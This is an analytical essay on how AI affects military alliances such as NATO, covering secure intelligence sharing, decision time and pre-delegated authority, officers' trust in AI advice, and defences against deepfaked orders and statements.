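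The answer also reveals some information about the allies' data. Ally A knows that it reported 4, so it can work out that B and C together reported 9. If A and B share their counts, they can work out C's as well. With only two allies, each could work out the other's count from the total. The same problem could arise with targets. If the system reports a missile site in a place that only one ally's satellites can see, the others will guess where the information came from.

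Secrecy also makes poisoned data harder to spot, because the allies lose some of the protection they get from comparing their data. Suppose an intruder changes C's count from 2 to 42. The total becomes 53, which may look odd, but the shares look random, so nobody can tell from them which ally's number is false. The allies could design the calculation to reject any count above 20 without displaying it. That would catch the 42, but not a false count of 12.

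This method adds up counts easily, but a classifier has to multiply and compare enormous quantities of numbers. With shares of this kind, the holders have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden values, which makes the work slower and dependent on reliable connections. Training a model at headquarters is therefore a more realistic use than finding targets during a battle. Lin-Greenberg gives no example of allies using the method for military intelligence. The method could ease the fear of exposing sources, but not the fear raised by the Turkish case, because a partner who receives a target can use it however it likes.

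### NATO's arrangements in 2026

NATO members still decide for themselves what intelligence to share, when and with whom. Zuber and Herr write that the alliance has no central intelligence agency and 32 separate national processes for producing intelligence. NATO's Intelligence Fusion Centre combines what members send, but national restrictions and uneven trust limit its work. The alliance's surveillance policy includes a "responsibility to share", but compliance is voluntary.

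They recommend a federated cloud, in which allies would keep ownership and control of their data while NATO supplied common processing, labels and access controls. They contrast NATO with Ukraine, whose Delta system reduced the time between detecting and attacking a target from about 72 hours to roughly two minutes. Ukraine has a single command, though, and did not need 32 governments' permission to combine the data. Allies also impose different security rules on cloud providers. France, Germany and the United States each require their own certification. Zuber and Herr argue that these separate requirements harm interoperability without making anyone safer, and that NATO should judge providers by technical safeguards before it considers where their servers are.

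That advice would benefit Amazon, which sponsored the brief, and gives little weight to European governments' worries about depending on American suppliers. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that allies are hiring domestic companies to build up their own cloud services.

Some sharing has still improved. All 32 members have access to NATO's Maven system, according to Forces News, so they have at least one common place to put information. In a separate programme, 18 allies agreed to combine national and commercial satellites into a "virtual constellation" called Aquila, which became operational in December 2025, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space APSS programme reaches initial operational capability*. Turkey, the ally Lin-Greenberg used to illustrate misuse of intelligence, is building two more satellites that will contribute to Aquila, according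 to Breaking Defense's *Eight NATO allies to create new satellite mega constellation* (2026). This suggests that allies may welcome data from a state even when they hesitate to send it theirs. How much the programme helps with training AI will depend on whether members release the image files or only their analysis.

Allies can avoid some of the secrecy by buying data from companies. On 17 November 2026, NATO (2026) and the US Space Force announced a Global Data Marketplace to speed up the purchase of commercial data, products and services. Bluestaq runs the marketplace, which covers activity in space, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO launches marketplace for commercial space data* (2026). The Space Force already had a contractor-run marketplace of the same name, and its main buying office had spent $76.8 million through it, according to *National Security Space* (2026) by GAO,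 the US Congress's audit office.

When several allies buy the same commercial data, none of them has to expose its own satellites. Lynch had complained in May that such data entered NATO's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds". The marketplace offers a regular route for data on objects in orbit, but that data would not teach a classifier to find missile sites on the ground. If an ally combines commercial data with its own secret images, the result may still fall under that ally's secrecy rules. Commercial data can also be false, and Zuber and Herr warn that it can be manipulated and that people need to check it.

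NATO's planned combat cloud could bring more of these sources together. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, presented the project to the 32 members on 25 November 2026, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). The project draws on Ukraine's experience, relies heavily on industry and should be operating in 2027. Members will still have to decide which of their files to put into the cloud.

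## Deciding together under time pressure and unequal trust

Allies who see the same picture of a battlefield still have to agree on how to respond. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to leave them less time to do so, and illustrates this with an American exercise that had taken place by late 2019. A sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it, so the command network automatically sent a reconnaissance platform to look more closely. AI software then chose the best available unit to attack the ship, and the network passed the targeting data to a nearby American destroyer. General David Goldfein, the Air Force's chief of staff, said this was no longer just a slide presentation.

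Only one government had to approve that simulated attack, but an alliance might need approval from several. Lin-Greenberg imagines allies receiving intelligence during a crisis that a rival is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. Allied leaders might disagree about how to respond, and the launchers would be harder to find once they had left.

AI has since sped up real targeting. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a version of which NATO later bought, to cut targeting time by a factor of 100. Twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets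 in a short time.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up target selection, but not that it leaves governments less time to bargain. Kahn and colleagues describe American commanders working through targets in a war their government had already decided to fight. Allies that had agreed in advance on what their forces may attack could use such a system without consulting one another about each target.

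Faster detection can give governments more time to decide. If an enemy needs two weeks to prepare an invasion, software that notices the preparations on the second day instead of the fifth adds three days for debate. Lin-Greenberg's argument is strongest when the target is about to disappear or the enemy has sped up too. He expects rivals to use AI in their own command networks, and to attack more often if autonomous weapons spare them casualties. His evidence on command is mostly about their intentions, such as a Chinese military publication that described the software that had mastered the board game Go as having "enormous potential" for command.

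AI could also slow down decisions at the top of government, according to a group of technology and regional experts whom the Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked to think through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. This would worsen the problem Lin-Greenberg describes if AI also helped the enemy move faster, because allies would need more time to decide and have less of it.

### Authority given in advance

NATO has lost decision time before. Drawing on a 1991 book by Paul Stares, Lin-Greenberg writes that until 1978 analysts expected the Warsaw Pact to need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe. NATO's leaders would have had one week of those 30 days to decide on a response. As the Warsaw Pact modernised its forces, the estimates fell to 14 days for preparation and four for the decision.

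The warning time thus fell by 16 days, but the time for debate fell by only three. The rest, which shrank from 23 days to 10, was presumably for NATO's forces to prepare. If so, most of the lost time came from military preparation, and an alliance can protect some of its time for debate by making its forces quicker to respond, which AI might help with.

NATO's main answer was pre-delegation, which gave senior commanders more authority in advance to order defensive measures in defined circumstances when there was no time for political approval. NATO also improved the communications governments used to consult one another and held more exercises in raising the alarm and mobilising troops.

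NATO considered pre-delegation again when it developed a defence against ballistic missiles. A missile aimed at Europe would arrive before governments could confer, so commanders would have to decide whether to shoot it down under rules written beforehand. In 2010 a group of experts advising on NATO's strategy recommended delegating authority to respond to missile and cyber attacks.

Both precedents are defensive. Governments can agree fairly easily that someone should shoot down a missile heading for one of their cities. It is much harder for them to agree in advance to bomb missile launchers in a rival's territory, because the attack might start the war that some of the allies hoped to avoid. With pre-delegation, governments still have to argue about this, but they do so in peacetime, when they have more time and know less about the crisis.

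Lin-Greenberg acknowledges two risks of pre-delegation. A junior commander may use force in a way that allied governments did not want, and an enemy has more opportunities to trick someone into acting. A forged report of an incoming attack, for instance, could set off a response before any minister had seen the report. Pre-delegation could also increase the fear of entrapment, since a government would be trusting another country's officers as well as its leaders. Limiting commanders' authority reduces these dangers. Governments could let them intercept missiles and move troops to safety, but still require a political decision for attacks on enemy territory.

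Governments would also have to decide how to treat an enemy's machines. Lin-Greenberg asks whether air defences should respond to an autonomous drone as they would to a piloted aircraft, and what allies should do if a rival blames an attack on a faulty algorithm. He found that existing law and doctrine gave little guidance. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump argued that this called for a different response than the downing of a piloted aircraft would have. An ally might disagree, and a commander with only minutes to act could not resolve the disagreement.

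### Trust in outputs that nobody can explain

A commander who doubts a human analyst's conclusion can ask how the analyst reached it, but many AI systems can't explain their conclusions. A neural network passes data through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the settings of those calculations until the network's answers improve. The answers may be accurate, but even the engineers who built the network often can't say why it gave a particular one. In 2019 the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command said he was not yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video, because it was not consistently accurate.

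Lin-Greenberg thinks this uncertainty will cause more trouble in an alliance because some allies trust AI more than others. He cites a 2018 Ipsos survey that asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence".

| Country | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Japan | 13% |
| South Korea | 17% |
| Canada | 21% |
| United States | 25% |
| Spain | 34% |
| Poland | 40% |
| Turkey | 43% |

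The differences are large, but the respondents were members of the public answering questions about AI in general. Officers have different training, and they will judge a particular system whose test results they may have seen. Respondents could also choose a neutral answer, so the 13% in Japan does not mean that the other 87% distrusted AI.

The argument also depends on allies differing in how much they trust AI. If every ally thought a targeting program unreliable, they could agree to ignore it. They would struggle to agree when one government wants to act on the program's warning and another wants a person to check it first. The allies most willing to rely on AI may not be those best able to judge it. In the survey, Spain and Turkey had more trusting publics than the United States, but they scored lower on the index of AI readiness that Lin-Greenberg uses elsewhere.

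### Experiments since 2020

Lin-Greenberg has since helped to answer a question he left open, whether officials trust information from AI as much as other information. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to favour military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops than when the accident involved only human operators, so Washington may have little sympathy for a rival that blames a faulty algorithm.

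These results make it easier to imagine allies disagreeing. If two governments received the same warning, one from software and the other from its analysts, the first might hesitate while the second wanted to act. All the participants were American, though, so the experiments did not test this.

AI's role in the decision also seems to matter. For *Bolts from the blue*, summarised by Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had it as an aid, and some faced a system with authority to make its own decisions. Those in the last group hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. Those with AI as an aid behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis.

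Whyte's result is reassuring about the decision-support software that Lin-Greenberg mostly discusses. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 experiments, in which experts became more cautious even when AI only analysed intelligence. The safest reading is that professionals become wary when AI takes over judgements they regard as their own, and that they differ on which judgements those are.

Caution helps only if people are cautious about the right things. They may follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the answer.

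The researchers measured both mistakes in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

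On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These figures understate the danger because they appear to include trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public in the researchers' statistical model. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, with 77% right against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public.

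Kahn and colleagues found almost the same rate of algorithm aversion among the cadets (44.4% of trials) and the public (45.1%). The advice was designed to be right about half the time, so rates this high would mean that people rejected correct advice in about nine cases out of ten. It seems likelier that the count includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

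Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. The effect of testing may be the study's most useful finding for an alliance. If officers in other armies respond in the same way, allies could narrow their differences by sharing test results, even when nobody can explain how the system works. Civilians in the comparison group showed no such sensitivity to testing, which suggests that officers would need the right training first.

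Oversight also affects trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier account for the Modern War Institute, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers and more than 800 answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it.

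On a scale from 0 to 1, international regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, or 0.10 after Lushenko adjusted for other factors such as the officers' politics. Average trust was 0.66 with American regulation and 0.67 with international regulation, a difference too small to be meaningful. So the officers wanted oversight of the technology, but the survey gives little reason to think that an alliance would provide it better than a national government. Civilian deaths affected trust far more, and the highest number lowered it by 0.31.

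Lushenko also varied which other country had adopted the technology, but it made no difference whether this was an adversary, a partner or a NATO ally such as France or Turkey. This is weak evidence against the idea that officers follow their allies' example. However, the officers were rating technology used by their own army, and most of the descriptions dealt with its performance in battle. Lushenko believes that the same attitudes would apply to advice on strategy, but the survey did not cover warnings from an ally's system, the case that matters most for Lin-Greenberg.

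Attitudes also vary within one country's forces. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 American officer cadets in November 2023. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. Even if an alliance agrees on a policy at headquarters, younger officers from several countries could therefore rely on AI more than their commanders intended.

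None of these experiments measures disagreement among allies. Lushenko cites research by Marina Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations as the American officers he studied. If that holds more widely, training may bring officers' views closer together than the 2018 survey of publics suggests. But Britain and the United States are unusually close allies, and officers who weigh the same considerations can still reach different conclusions.

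Another of Whyte's simulations comes closer to a multinational test. According to the VCU Wilder School, he recruited nearly 700 homeland security and emergency management workers from four NATO countries (Germany, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and presented them with a crisis involving interference by a foreign government. But the abstract of the resulting article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025), describes the participants as coming from across the United States, so it is uncertain which countries the sample covered.

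The abstract reports that people became less assertive when they saw AI shaping important events, and that their training affected how strongly they reacted. Those who believed AI could fully replace their professional work showed no such restraint. This contrast is between people with different beliefs about AI rather than different nationalities, which suggests that two officials from the same country might disagree about a machine's advice as sharply as two from different countries.

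### Forged orders and false statements

If an enemy cannot break an alliance's trust in its machines, it can attack the trust between members. Armies have long used such tricks, and an American field manual lists false radio or telephone orders among the legitimate ruses of war. Lin-Greenberg worries about deepfakes, AI-generated video or audio that imitates a real person. In the method he describes, one network produces fakes and another tries to distinguish them from genuine recordings. The first network improves until the second can no longer tell the difference.

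An enemy could imitate an allied commander's voice to order troops away from a position, or send them false satellite images. Lin-Greenberg thinks multinational forces are easier to fool because their members may not know one another's procedures. An American captain might notice that a fake order from an American general was oddly worded, but miss the same clue in one from a Polish general. Stress and haste would make this mistake more likely.

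Still, armies can require that orders arrive over an encrypted network or carry a code, and a deepfake of a commander's voice provides neither. The danger is greatest when troops use ordinary telephones and video calls, as they might in a hastily assembled coalition whose secure radios do not work together. Lin-Greenberg's claim that looser coalitions will suffer more from AI is most plausible in such cases.

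Forgeries can target governments without entering a military network. A fake recording could show a leader questioning the value of the alliance, which would feed fears of abandonment, or threatening a rival, which would feed fears of entrapment. Such fears have some basis. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that states fail to honour their alliance commitments about half the time, and he notes that Trump openly questioned in 2018 whether the United States should defend Montenegro. A forgery is easier to pass off when the leader has already said something similar.

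Events since the article appeared show that enemies try both kinds of forgery. In April 2020 hackers placed a letter on the website of a Polish military academy, supposedly from its commander, that urged Polish soldiers to oppose the American military presence. The letter directly attacked relations between allies but required no AI. In March 2022 a fake video made with AI showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. This forgery targeted a single country's army. Zelensky quickly replied with a genuine video, and the fake had little visible effect.

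Leaders can guard against deepfakes fairly well by calling one another, but the public cannot, so Lin-Greenberg expects governments to lose time persuading voters that a statement attributed to an ally is fake. He recommends preparing public communication in advance and points to NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which develops ways to counter disinformation. He also suggests that allies set up agencies to find deepfakes and warn the public and military units about them, though he doubts that all members would supply the staff and money.

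Such agencies would rely partly on detection software, but a forger with access to the software can train a deepfake model to evade it. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 recordings, of which 10 are forged, and its software catches 95% of forgeries but also flags 1% of genuine recordings. It will catch nine or ten forgeries and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms will be wrong. Staff would have to check every alarm or learn to ignore them.

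Procedures are more dependable because they don't require anyone to recognise a fake. An officer who receives a surprising order can call back on a known line or ask for a code, however good the voice sounds. Lin-Greenberg recommends both procedural and technical safeguards for command networks but doesn't go into this detail. Checking takes time, though. An officer ordered to move a brigade can usually spare two minutes for a call, but one with pre-delegated authority to shoot down an incoming missile may not be able to. Allies therefore need to secure the sensors and communications that officer will rely on before they delegate the authority.
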